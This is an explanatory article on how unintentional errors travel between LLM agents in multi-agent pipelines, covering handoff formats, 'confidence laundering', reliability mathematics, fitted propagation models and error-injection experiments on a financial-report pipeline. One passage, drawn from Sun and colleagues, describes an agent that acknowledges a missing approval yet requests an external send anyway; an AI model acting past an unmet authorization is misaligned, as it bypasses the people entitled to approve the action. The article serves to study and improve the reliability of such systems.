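# When one AI agent's output is another agent's input: how errors travel and how the handoff can be designed

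## What a handoff between agents is, and what gets lost in it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task. The model reads the task, picks an action such as running a web search or a short piece of code, receives the result as text and picks the next action, until it stops and returns an answer. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) count both the model and the harness as the agent. In their account, the harness builds the text that the model reads, calls the tools, tracks state, and schedules checks and recovery. The model can use only what it learned in training and the text that the harness supplies.

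Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe an agent's loop in three equations. At step *t* the agent has a history *h*ₜ of what it has done and seen. It picks an action *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ), the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ), and both are added to the history, so *h*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ). A single agent keeps one history for the whole job, so step 40 can draw on anything from step 3. If two agents split the job, the second starts its own history, which includes the first agent's work only as a compressed message. Kim and colleagues call the drawback of this compression a coordination tax. Developers accept it because, as Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) explain in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, many jobs require more than one model call can fit in its context window (the text it can take in at once), can do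 reliably, or is permitted to do.

In a handoff, an upstream agent produces a result and passes it to a downstream agent, which then relies on it. The concrete thing passed between them is called the artifact. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handoffs from ordinary communication because a handoff transfers responsibility for what happens next as well as information, since the downstream agent may execute the artifact or build on it.

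The errors at issue here are unintentional, such as a misread table, a wrong guess, or a requirement left out of a summary. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) stresses that such errors can spread without an adversary, because agents that follow their instructions faithfully will pass them on. Deliberate manipulation of agents is a separate research field, and it matters here only when a safeguard against unintentional errors depends on nobody tampering with it.

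### Who passes messages to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Arunkumar and colleagues sort existing systems into three main patterns. In a chain, each agent works on the output of the one before. Their standard example is MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company. A product-manager agent writes a requirements document, an architect agent turns it into a design, and an engineer agent turns the design into code. Each document is the strict input for the next role. In a star, a central agent, usually called the orchestrator, gives subtasks to specialists and collects their results. A hierarchy has several such levels. In a mesh, agents exchange messages without a fixed center. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) also lists the shared message pool, a common store that agents use instead of direct messages.

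Debate is a mesh in which agents exchange answers under set rules. In the version that *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes, every agent first answers the question alone. Each then receives all the other agents' answers and may revise its own, and a vote decides the final answer.

Systems with the same label can differ in ways that matter for errors. In the chain of that same paper, each agent receives the answers of all the agents before it, while in Singh and Pawar's chain it receives only the last one. The third agent can therefore notice that the first two disagree only in the first design. *MESA* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, adds that a topology determines only which messages are possible, not which ones shape the final output. It also distinguishes systems that copy one role several times, as in debate and voting, from systems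 of specialists with different context and tools. A debater can check an incoming message independently because it has the question and can work it out again, but a specialist late in a pipeline may have neither the documents nor the tools to do so.

### What crosses, and what drops out

Most artifacts take one of four forms.

| Artifact | What the downstream agent gets | What the form does not show |
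|---|---|---|
| Free-text summary | A few sentences or pages of prose | What the upstream agent read and left out |
| Structured record | Named fields with values | Whether the extracted values are correct |
| Tool call | A tool name and its arguments | Whether this was the right tool, and how close the runner-up came |
| Shared memory entry | A stored statement, perhaps days old | Who wrote it, on what evidence, and whether it still holds |

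The designer can choose what one agent passes to the next. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which studies one model taking over a half-finished coding job from another, compares three options for what the second model receives: the full log of the run, word for word; a summary plus the current state of the work; or only the original task and that state. In practice, the downstream agent often works from a summary, plan or other intermediate document (Sun, Wang and colleagues, *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, 2026).

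Sometimes a handoff omits a detail that the receiving agent needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language models that build AI agents, includes a case in which an orchestrator briefed a coding agent through two free-text arguments, "task" and "context". The design did not require the orchestrator to include the interface specification verbatim, and the brief left out the name of the field that would hold the document under review, file_data. The coding agent guessed plausible names instead and wrote a program that looked for fields called content, data or b64, so the program never received the document.

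Sun and colleagues describe a loss that is harder to spot because the words survive. A reviewing agent finds that nobody has approved sharing a vendor summary outside the company. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing but requests the send anyway. In their terms, the information kept its semantic availability, since the next agent could still read it, but lost its operational preservation, since it no longer stopped the agent from acting. A text search for "approval" would not detect this loss. They break a binding condition into four parts that a handoff has to keep: the order to stop, the unmet prerequisite, the authority who can resolve it, and the permissible fallback.

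### A colleague and an agent as readers

People also lose information when they hand work to each other. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, decision-makers who do not learn how strong the experts' evidence is have to guess, and may guess wrong. But a person who gets a doubtful memo can ask the colleague who wrote it, open the source, or check the figures before using them because she remembers that this colleague was wrong recently.

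An agent can have equivalents of all three, if somebody builds them. To ask back, it needs a return channel, and the upstream agent or at least its log must still be available. To open the source, it needs access. To discount an unreliable sender, it needs a track record that outlasts the single run, and a fresh model call starts without one. The typical sequential pipeline, as Singh and Pawar describe it, has none of these. Each agent receives its predecessor's text with no record of sources, no confidence scores and no access to the underlying documents. The last agent in their test pipeline is a reviewer, but it can check only whether the report is internally consistent, so a false figure that the text uses consistently gets through.

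Singh and Pawar overgeneralize when they say that every agent trusts its predecessor completely. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), receiving agents moved partway back toward the judgment they had given on the evidence alone. That kind of correction requires evidence, and an agent that sees only the previous agent's text has very little.

### An invented example: one contract, two dates

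The following case is invented. A law firm runs three agents in a chain. The first reads a scanned services contract and extracts its date. The cover page carries 3 March 2026, the signature page 16 March 2026, and nothing in the text settles which one counts. Run this agent twenty times and it returns 16 March in eleven runs and 3 March in nine, a split of 55% to 45%. In the run that matters it outputs one line of JSON, a common format for data in named fields:

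`{"contract_date": "2026-03-16"}`

The second agent applies the rule that the client may withdraw within 30 days of the contract date, and computes a deadline of 15 April. The third agent writes to the client that they may withdraw until 15 April 2026. But if the date on the cover page was right, the deadline was 2 April, and a client who relies on the letter and tries to withdraw on 10 April has already lost the right to do so.

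A schema is a fixed list of fields and types that a structured message must follow. Here it requires one field, contract_date, holding a date. Software can check this automatically, and the message passes. It would also pass with 2026-03-03 or 1926-03-16, because a format check can't detect whether the date is correct. Wang and colleagues make a related point about stored data. A classical integrity check can show that an item in an agent's memory hasn't changed since it was stored, but the item may still be false. Detecting that requires examining the item's origin and meaning.

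Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a calibrated agent is 80% confident in each of many claims, about 80% of them are true. Calibration is a property of many claims together, so it can't be judged from a single one. Suppose the first agent is perfectly calibrated and handles a hundred contracts like this one. Then about 45 of the hundred letters give a wrong deadline. If the agent's confidence isn't passed on, those 45 look exactly like the other 55, and its calibration doesn't help the client.

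Provenance is the record of where a claim came from, what supports it and how it has changed since. For the contract date, it might read "signature page; cover page differs". Provenance differs from a probability. Padilla, Powell and colleagues, writing about forecasts for human readers, distinguish direct uncertainty about a fact or number, which a probability can express, from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the knowledge behind it. The 55% expresses direct uncertainty, while a blurred scan is a source of indirect uncertainty. The client letter omits both, along with the contract date itself, and contains only the deadline computed from that date.

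Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people can justifiably rely on, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. As Wang and colleagues use the terms, a fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the service was supposed to deliver. Here, the fault is the unresolved choice between two dates. If the choice was wrong, the error is the date in the record and the failure is the letter, even though the second agent's arithmetic is correct. An agent can repair the error before it causes a failure, but only if something in the chain gives it reason to look. If 16 March happens to be right, there is no error, and checking that one letter would not reveal that the process fails almost half the time.

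### Confidence laundering

Shi and colleagues call this pattern confidence laundering. A doubtful decision looks reliable to the next agent because it arrives in a clean, well-formed format. In their formal sketch, the upstream agent's state before it commits is a probability distribution π over the possible artifacts. The interface, or the format the next component accepts, is a function Φ that maps the distribution to a single artifact, *y*\* = Φ(π). Many different distributions yield the same artifact. In their example, an agent must pick one of three search queries. The probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one state and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in the other. If the interface takes the top query, both states send the same string to the search tool, and nothing in that string shows whether the choice was nearly certain or nearly a tie.

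They use entropy, *H*(π) = −Σ π(*y*) log π(*y*), to measure what is lost. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. The first state has about 0.33 bits and the second about 1.58, almost the maximum for three options. The contract agent's 55–45 split has 0.99 bits of a possible 1. In every case, the message the agent sends has zero entropy.

This limits what the downstream agent can do by thinking harder. Any estimate of doubt computed from *y*\* alone must be the same for both states, since the input is the same. Shi and colleagues therefore separate propagation, where some trace of the original doubt survives the handoff, from re-estimation, where the receiver judges the artifact afresh. The argument is sound, but it applies only when the receiver has nothing but the artifact. A second agent that also has the scanned contract can find the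 two dates for itself, and Shi and colleagues grant that such re-estimation is useful and often necessary. The distribution is also an idealization, since no language model keeps a table of odds for contract dates. In their tests, Shi and colleagues have to approximate the distribution by sampling twenty answers to each question and grouping them by meaning.

The word "laundering" adds a claim about behavior to the claim about information, namely that the downstream agent over-relies on output that looks sound. A complete tool call looks ready to execute, a fluent answer looks reasoned, and a filled JSON field looks validated. How far receiving agents mistake good form for good evidence is an empirical question that the mathematics doesn't settle. So is whether they act differently when a handoff carries an uncertainty signal, which is anything sent with an artifact that indicates how doubtful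 it is. Shi and colleagues tested several such signals, from a bare score to the model's internal states.

Dropping a doubt loses something useful only if the doubt would have changed what the second agent does. In the contract case, the 45% chance that the other date is right should change the deadline. The likelier date is the sensible entry for a database, but the earlier deadline is the sensible one to use, because acting thirteen days early does the client little harm, while acting late forfeits the right entirely. The first agent can't weigh those risks because it doesn't know what the date is for. The second agent could, but it would need more than a confidence of 0.55, which shows that the date is uncertain but not that the alternative is 3 March. If the message also includes the second date, the second agent can compute both deadlines and pass on 2 April as the safe one, provided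 that its instructions or training lead it to use the extra field.

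## Mathematical models of how an error travels

### The product rule

If each agent in a chain does its part correctly with probability *p*, a chain of *n* agents is correct throughout with probability *p*ⁿ. Reliability engineers call this Lusser's law, and practitioners quote it as a warning about agent pipelines. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly calculates that when each agent is right 98% of the time, a chain of five is correct throughout 90.4% of the time and a chain of ten 81.7% of the time. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) calculates that a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time when each step succeeds 95% of the time.

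The rule assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later agent corrects an earlier mistake, and neither assumption is safe for language models. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calls the formula an "intuition pump" because a model that misreads a constraint early tends to get everything that depends on it wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the range of possible reliability when errors may be dependent but still can't be corrected. At best, the chain is as reliable as its weakest stage, and at worst, its failure rate is the sum of the stages' failure rates. For ten stages that are each 95% reliable, the chain's reliability could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

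The product rule can be far off when some jobs are harder than others. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with each of five steps 95% likely to succeed, and half are hard, with each step 55% likely to succeed. Every step then has an average accuracy of 75%, so the rule predicts that 24% of jobs succeed. But 77% of the easy jobs and 5% of the hard ones succeed, or 41% overall. The actual rate is higher because errors cluster in the hard jobs, so fewer jobs contain an error.

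*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that multiplying the agents' stated confidences gives a different quantity from multiplying their average accuracies. The error in the product of stated confidences has two parts. One comes from the gap between the confidences stated on this job and the agents' average accuracies, and the other from the dependence between steps. The two parts can have opposite signs. In the example above, they cancel on average, because agents that state 95% on easy jobs and 55% on hard ones produce products of 77% and 5%, whose mean is the correct 41%. When the parts don't cancel, a wrong product doesn't show which of them caused the error.

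Clustered errors are good for a chain but bad for a panel of reviewers. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that copies of the final agent can't mask an error that they all receive from the same upstream stage. Five copies of the agent that computes the withdrawal deadline would all start from 16 March and arrive at 15 April. Even without a shared input, agents often share training data and fail on the same items. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this breaks the independence that classical results on voting require.

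The O'Reilly article adds a validation gate at every handoff to correct errors. If the gate catches a share *v* of the errors, each step's accuracy rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*v*. With *p* = 0.98 and *v* = 0.9, each step is 99.8% accurate, and the accuracy of a ten-agent chain rises from 81.7% to 98.0%. This estimate is too optimistic. The gate that the article recommends is mainly a schema check, which would pass a wrong date in the right format. The formula also assumes that the gate repairs every error it catches and never damages correct work.

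*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* drops those last two assumptions. It gives a check four rates: how often it flags a real error, how often it then fixes it, how often it flags correct work, and how often the needless "correction" does damage. The check helps only if

(1 − *p*) × catch rate × fix rate > *p* × false-alarm rate × breakage rate.

A gate that catches and fixes 90% of the same 98% agent's errors can still lower accuracy. If it also flags 5% of correct outputs and ruins half of those, accuracy per step falls to 97.4%, so the chain would do better without the gate. This happens because correct outputs far outnumber errors when the agent is already accurate, so even a small share of ruined outputs can exceed the number of errors fixed.

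### Repair and harm

A downstream agent can do what the gate does without anybody having designed it as a check. It may notice that an inherited figure is wrong and correct it, or it may take a correct figure and spoil it. Let the repair rate *r* be the chance that a step turns a wrong input into a right output, and the harm rate *h* the chance that it turns a right input into a wrong output. If *q*ₖ is the share of runs that are wrong after *k* steps, then

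*q*ₖ₊₁ = *q*ₖ(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*ₖ)*h*.

The runs that are wrong after the next step are those that were wrong and were not corrected, plus those that were right until the step introduced an error. The product rule is the special case *r* = 0, in which wrong runs are never corrected.

If steps can repair errors, the share of wrong runs levels off below 100%, at *h*/(*h* + *r*). At that level, each step repairs as many runs as it spoils. With *h* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.20, the level is 20%.

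| Steps | Wrong with 5% harm and no repair | Wrong with 5% harm and 20% repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 19.9% |

The error rate of the first artifact does not change the settling point. Each step closes a fraction *h* + *r* of the remaining distance to that point, here a quarter. If the first artifact is wrong in 40% of runs, five further steps reduce the error rate to 24.7%, and more steps would bring it closer to 20%. A chain of mediocre agents can therefore improve on a bad start, which is impossible under the product rule.

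Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same curve for a single model that repeatedly revises its own answer. They build on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which split self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. They estimated both rates from one round of revision and used them to predict later rounds. The predictions closely matched five actual rounds on eight models and eight datasets, from school mathematics to programming. This setting favors the theory, because the same model faces the same question in every round and sees only its previous answer, so there is good reason to expect constant rates. In a pipeline of different agents, like the one in the contract example, each step has its own rates.

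The settling point is also the break-even point. A step lowers the share of wrong runs only if the share it receives is above *h*/(*h* + *r*), so the same reviewer can help after a weak agent and do damage after a strong one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states this as a requirement on the repair rate, which must be more than three times the harm rate when 75% of inputs are right and more than nineteen times the harm rate when 95% are right. A reviewer that spoils over 5.3% of correct inputs therefore makes a 95%-accurate agent's output worse even if it repairs every error. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports the same base-rate effect and describes it as especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. A review step that helped a weaker model may need to be removed after an upgrade.

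Accuracy before and after a step isn't enough to work out how often the step spoils right answers and how often it repairs wrong ones. Reitich revisits a published test in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right at first and 183 after one round of self-correction. The model spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and repaired between none and all nine of the wrong ones. Calculating the two rates requires a log of each item's result before and after the step.

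A model with only two states, right and wrong, is crude, because an artifact can be partly wrong or carry a warning. Singh and Pawar's model of the hallucination snowball has four states.

### What a reader can't recover

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes exact why a downstream agent needs evidence of its own to repair an inherited error. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the upstream agent's context, and *M* the message it writes from *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*;*C*) measures, in bits, how much *C* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. The theorem states that

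*I*(*Y*;*M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*;*C*).

Processing can lose information about the answer but can't add any. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) concludes that a single agent with the full context *C* can always do at least as well as a second agent that sees only the message *M*. This is because an agent with *C* can write *M* itself and then apply whatever rule the second agent would have applied to it. The second agent can't generally recover *C* from *M*, since many contexts can lead to the same message.

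The theorem applies only when the second agent has no evidence besides the first agent's message. If the second agent can also open the scanned contract, query a database or run the code, it has further evidence *E*. The relevant quantity is then *I*(*Y*;*M*,*E*), which can be larger than *I*(*Y*;*M*) and even larger than *I*(*Y*;*C*). Knowledge from training also counts as evidence. A downstream agent can correct a wrong capital city from memory, but not a wrong date in a private contract. Repair rates should therefore be higher for public facts and checkable arithmetic than for details that only one agent has seen.

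Tran and Kiela's conclusion also applies to the best possible reader, and actual models fall short of that. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for the result in practice: both systems get the same budget of reasoning tokens, and the single agent reasons as well over a long context as over a short one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) objects mainly to the second condition. It notes that in Tran and Kiela's own experiments, the multi-agent system did better than the single agent when they heavily damaged the context by masking and replacing parts of it. It also describes an extreme case in which researchers split a Towers of Hanoi puzzle (moving a stack of disks between pegs one at a time) into a million single moves, with a vote on each. Each agent saw only what its own move required, and the error rate per move stayed flat as the puzzle grew. A short message can thus help a model that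 would have lost track of the task in the full log, because it removes distraction, but it still has to contain what the next step needs.

### What a confidence signal is worth

An upstream agent often can't pass on its whole context, but it can pass on a number. How useful that number is depends on what the downstream agent can do with it.

In an invented case, half of all incoming items are 55% likely to be right and half are 95% likely. Acting on a wrong item costs 100. For 10, the reader can buy a perfect check that finds and fixes any error.

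Without a signal, all items look alike. Each has a 75% chance of being right, so accepting one costs 25 on average while checking it costs 10, and the best policy is to check everything. With an honest signal, the reader checks the 55% items, since accepting one would cost 45 on average, and accepts the 95% items at an average cost of 5. The average cost per item falls from 10 to 7.5. But if the upstream agent labels every item 95% and the reader believes it, the reader checks nothing and the average cost rises to 25.

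| Signal on each item | Best policy if the reader believes it | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Check everything | 10 |
| 55% or 95%, honestly | Check only the 55% items | 7.5 |
| 95% on everything | Check nothing | 25 |
| 75% on everything | Check everything | 10 |

In this example, the honest signal saves 2.5 per item compared with no signal, and the false one costs an extra 15. A reader who suspects overconfidence would do better to ignore the number. Calibration isn't enough either, as the last row shows. Reporting "75%" for every item is perfectly calibrated, because three quarters of the items are right, but it changes no decision because it doesn't separate the doubtful items from the good ones.

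The cost of a check matters just as much. Whatever the signal is, the reader should check everything if a check costs less than 5 and nothing if it costs more than 45. The honest signal has value only between those costs. Its value is highest, at 10 per item, when a check costs 25, where checking and accepting are equally good for a reader without a signal. Passing on a confidence score therefore makes little sense if downstream agents can't check what they receive.

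### Fitting a model to real agent runs

The calculations so far use made-up rates, but three groups of researchers have fitted models to recorded runs. Two groups did this to estimate how likely each agent's output is to be wrong, and the third to predict how far an injected error changes the result.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, treat errors as contamination. An output is wrong if the agent made a mistake of its own or if it accepted a wrong message from upstream. Let *u* be the agent's own chance of error, *r*ₚ the risk that upstream message *p* is wrong, and *α*ₚ the chance that the agent accepts the message if it is wrong. If all these events are independent, the risk of the output is

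risk = 1 − (1 − *u*) × ∏(1 − *α*ₚ*r*ₚ),

with one factor for each incoming message. Statisticians call this form a noisy-OR. The system takes *u* from the model's stated confidence or its token probabilities, and it asks the receiving agent itself how far it accepted each message. No training is necessary, and the score is available as soon as an agent has answered.

In one case, agents are asked how many hours each painter worked if a team of four painters works 3/8 of a day, every day, for three weeks. The right answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divide by four and get 47.25, and a third gets 189. A summarizing agent accepts the two wrong answers at 0.90 each and the right one at 0.30, then answers 47.25 with a stated uncertainty of 0.10. The upstream risks are 0.20 and 0.30 for the wrong answers and 0.05 for the right one. The formula gives a combined risk of 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985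 = 0.469, which is a far better warning than the stated 0.10.

The model's main limit is that accepting a message can never lower the computed risk, even when the message is right. In the same case, if the summarizer had fully accepted the correct agent's message, with everything else the same, the computed risk would have risen to 0.488, because every accepted message in a noisy-OR can only add risk. Rejecting a correct message, by contrast, never raises the computed risk. In a simple chain, the formula is the repair-and-harm recursion with harm rate *u* and repair rate (1 − *u*)(1 − *α*), so even a message that is certainly right leaves the receiver's risk at *u*, its own chance of error.

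Liu and colleagues tested whether the score separates wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the final answer, the median relative gain in AUROC over the last agent's own uncertainty was 7.3%. AUROC rose substantially in some settings, such as from 0.600 to 0.791 for one model on medical questions in a chain, and fell in a few others. The self-reported acceptance scores also matched what the agents did. Among agents that had received a wrong answer, those with the lowest scores repeated it 5% of the time and those with the highest 97%. But setting every acceptance to 1 lowered AUROC only slightly, usually by less than 0.02, so most of the benefit came from adding in the upstream risks.

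Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, remove the one-way restriction. Their model, IE-Prop, starts from the receiver's own error risk on the log-odds scale, where adjustments simply add up. A small neural network then reads the task, both agents' roles and both messages, and produces two adjustments: *δ*⁰ for the case that the sender was right and *δ*¹ for the case that it was wrong. The model weights them by the sender's estimated risk:

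log-odds of error = *b* + Σ[(1 − *r*ₚ)*δ*⁰ + *r*ₚ*δ*¹].

Either adjustment can be negative. A negative *δ*¹ represents a receiver that corrects a wrong message, and a positive *δ*⁰ represents a receiver that wrongly overrides a right one. As an invented example, suppose the receiver's own risk is 12% (*b* = −2), the sender's risk is 5%, *δ*⁰ = −1 and *δ*¹ = 2. The combined risk is then about 5.5%, so the reliable sender has lowered the receiver's risk, which a noisy-OR can't represent. However, IE-Prop needs training runs labelled for correctness, and it can score an exchange only after the receiver has answered.

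Ganguly and colleagues compared IE-Prop with a model that reads the receiver's text but not the sender's. On mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop had the higher AUROC in 46 of 54 combinations of topology, dataset, uncertainty measure and model size. In chains, carrying risk forward from earlier steps raised the average from 0.631 to 0.655. But the two adjustments may not capture correction and override. When the researchers supplied the senders' true correctness labels and then the reversed ones, the true labels gave better predictions in the chain, but the reversed labels did better in the hierarchy, by 0.283. Extra training on the true labels fixed this and left the ordinary predictions almost unchanged, so a model can predict errors about as well with a wrong account of how they travel.

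Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, predict the size of a disturbance instead of the probability of an error. Their model, REPA, compares two runs of the same task, one as it is and one with an injected error. A judge model scores how far each agent's input and output differ between the runs, on four counts: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance. REPA then fits two response maps for every agent. The map *A* predicts how differences in the source and in upstream messages change the agent's input, and the map *M* predicts how a change in the input changes the output:

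input change = *A* × (upstream changes), output change = *M* × (input change).

REPA predicts how an injected error will affect the final answer by multiplying the maps along each route from the error to the answer, then adding the products. If three agents in a row pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 of a difference, 0.36 of it reaches the end. REPA can also handle feedback loops, because it counts each round as a new step.

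The tests covered six workflows (a chain, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, feedback rounds and a mesh) on three Qwen models. REPA's ranking of conditions by how strongly errors spread had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A direct regression from the injected error to the final output, which ignores the steps between, had a correlation of 0.47. The size of the effect was harder to predict than the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, REPA's predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24, and those of direct regression by 0.25 to 0.26. The judge in this test also received notes about the injected error, with instructions not to treat them as evidence, so its scores weren't fully blind.

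In these runs, the effect of an error also depended strongly on where it entered. When the same factual error reached every agent through the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When it entered through a single agent's input, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points. Agents that had not seen the error could evidently still correct the answer, as one would expect from the data-processing argument.

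Yu and colleagues then used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, with 16% more tokens used. Much of that gain may come from the documents rather than the choice of agent, since the comparison included no randomly chosen agent. Giving the documents to REPA's chosen agent worked better than giving them to the agents at the start of the workflow, and it used 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving them to every agent. In a separate repair test, which did include random choice, the researchers disabled some agents' instructions and used each method to choose one agent to restore. REPA's choice raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, compared with 0.32 for the intact system.

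### Why fitted rates don't transfer

All of these models describe the runs their numbers came from. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, partly to test REPA across subjects. It has 1,500 questions in ten settings: seven subjects, from DNA to the Roman Empire, and three sets of questions that require combining several documents. REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the ten settings. Its mean error was 0.02 on DNA but 0.39 on photosynthesis, where its rank correlation was still good (0.82). A designer could use such a model to decide which handoff to fix first, but not to promise a failure rate.

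IE-Prop lost much of its advantage when Ganguly and colleagues trained it on two datasets and tested it on a third. In seven of nine comparisons, they could no longer distinguish its performance from that of PropUQ-MAS, which needs no training. Both groups used small open models, and Yu and colleagues mostly did too, so their results do not establish how the strongest current models would behave.

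Reitich's experiments show that even the two simple rates are properties of a particular arrangement of models, not of a single model. He gave one model's worked solution to another model, which then attempted the same arithmetic problem. When Llama 3.2 received solutions from Mistral, it repaired 40% of its own wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 80% and spoiled 6%, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%.

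How well these models predict accuracy also depends on the mix of tasks. Reitich pooled rates over five levels of difficulty, and they predicted accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 percentage points on average when the mix stayed the same. When the new problems all came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points, but that requires knowing each problem's level in advance, and on ordinary word problems he found no feature of the text that sorted them nearly as well.

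The contents of the handoff also change the rates of harm and repair. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only the task and the program, and 100 when also given a helper text from Mistral. The model, instructions and programs were the same both times, so a designer who adds a field to a message has to measure both rates again.

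## Experiments that plant an error and follow it down the chain

Error injection means planting a known error in a running system to follow it. The experimenters know the right value, the wrong value and when one replaced the other, so they can search every later message for the wrong value. An error an agent makes on its own is harder to study because somebody has to find it first.

Planted errors differ from natural ones, though, and the difference can bias results in either direction. Experimenters often choose where to plant errors at random, so many land in jobs that the agents find easy, where a later agent can correct them. Natural errors cluster in hard jobs, where the next agent is likely to fail too. A natural error can also fit its surroundings better. An agent that copies last year's cost instead of this year's passes on a genuine figure from the same filing, while a figure that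 a script has raised by 30% may not appear there. Injection also can't measure how often agents make errors, since the experimenters set that number.

### An altered figure in a financial report

Singh and Pawar injected errors into the kind of pipeline described earlier, in which each agent receives only its predecessor's text. A Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings with the US securities regulator, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini. The tasks came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about filings, each with a known answer. In 140 of them, a script could alter the figures involved. After the Researcher finished, the script changed two or three of its figures per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large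 numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

In their leading example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst computes an 8.3% rise over the previous year, the Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and adds supply-chain disruptions as the reason, and the Reviewer approves the analysis. The error passes through the four states of their model, first as a raw fact, then as a derived figure, then as a narrative, until it is finally invisible. A reader with the filing can look up the raw fact but has to recompute the 8.3%, and "headwinds" gives no figure to check.

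The example doesn't quite match the experiment. The change from 63.1 to 71.2 is 12.8%, so a script that shifts figures by at least 15% could not have produced it. The Writer's sentence also still includes the $71.2 billion figure, which anyone with the filing could check even at that stage.

Singh and Pawar ran two detectors on every agent's text. One was GPT-4o acting as a judge, which flagged whatever looked suspicious without access to the filings. The other was a program that compared the numbers with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the Researcher's text from before the change.

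| Text examined | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by the number matcher | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

By the last stage, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline itself hides errors. However, they calculated every rate over all 346 errors, even though some altered figures may have dropped out of the text. In a later experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, they counted how many altered figures remained. Without any checks, 96.8% were in the Researcher's text and 60.7% in the final report. If the first pipeline lost figures at the same rate, GPT-4o flagged 74% of the remaining errors at the first stage and 84% at the last. This comparison is rough, because the two pipelines used different models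 and a claim derived from an altered figure can remain after the figure is gone. Still, it means that the falling detection rate doesn't establish that the errors became harder to detect. Singh and Pawar also don't report how many correct figures the judge flagged, so it may have caught many errors by flagging a large share of all figures.

The paper's statement that every error was detectable at stage one is also wrong by its own numbers. A combined rate of 97.7% leaves eight errors that neither detector flagged there. The data do show that at least one detector flagged each error at some point in the four stages. At least seven errors were missed at the first stage and flagged later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each rewriting only destroys evidence.

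Stronger judges catch more errors but still miss some. Of five models that examined the Researcher's text, Llama 3 70B caught the fewest errors (51.4%) and Qwen3.5-397B the most (87.0%). The four models with results by error type all caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts. Without the filing, a model can judge only whether a figure is plausible, and a large company's costs could plausibly be 20% higher than they are. Singh and Pawar expect Qwen's rate to fall to between 60% and 65% by the fourth stage, but this is a projection from the earlier decline.

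### Gates at every handoff

The experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash compared three versions of the pipeline. The first had no checks, and the second had a check after the last agent. The third had a gate after every agent except the last, and each gate attached corrections for the next agent to use.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
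| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
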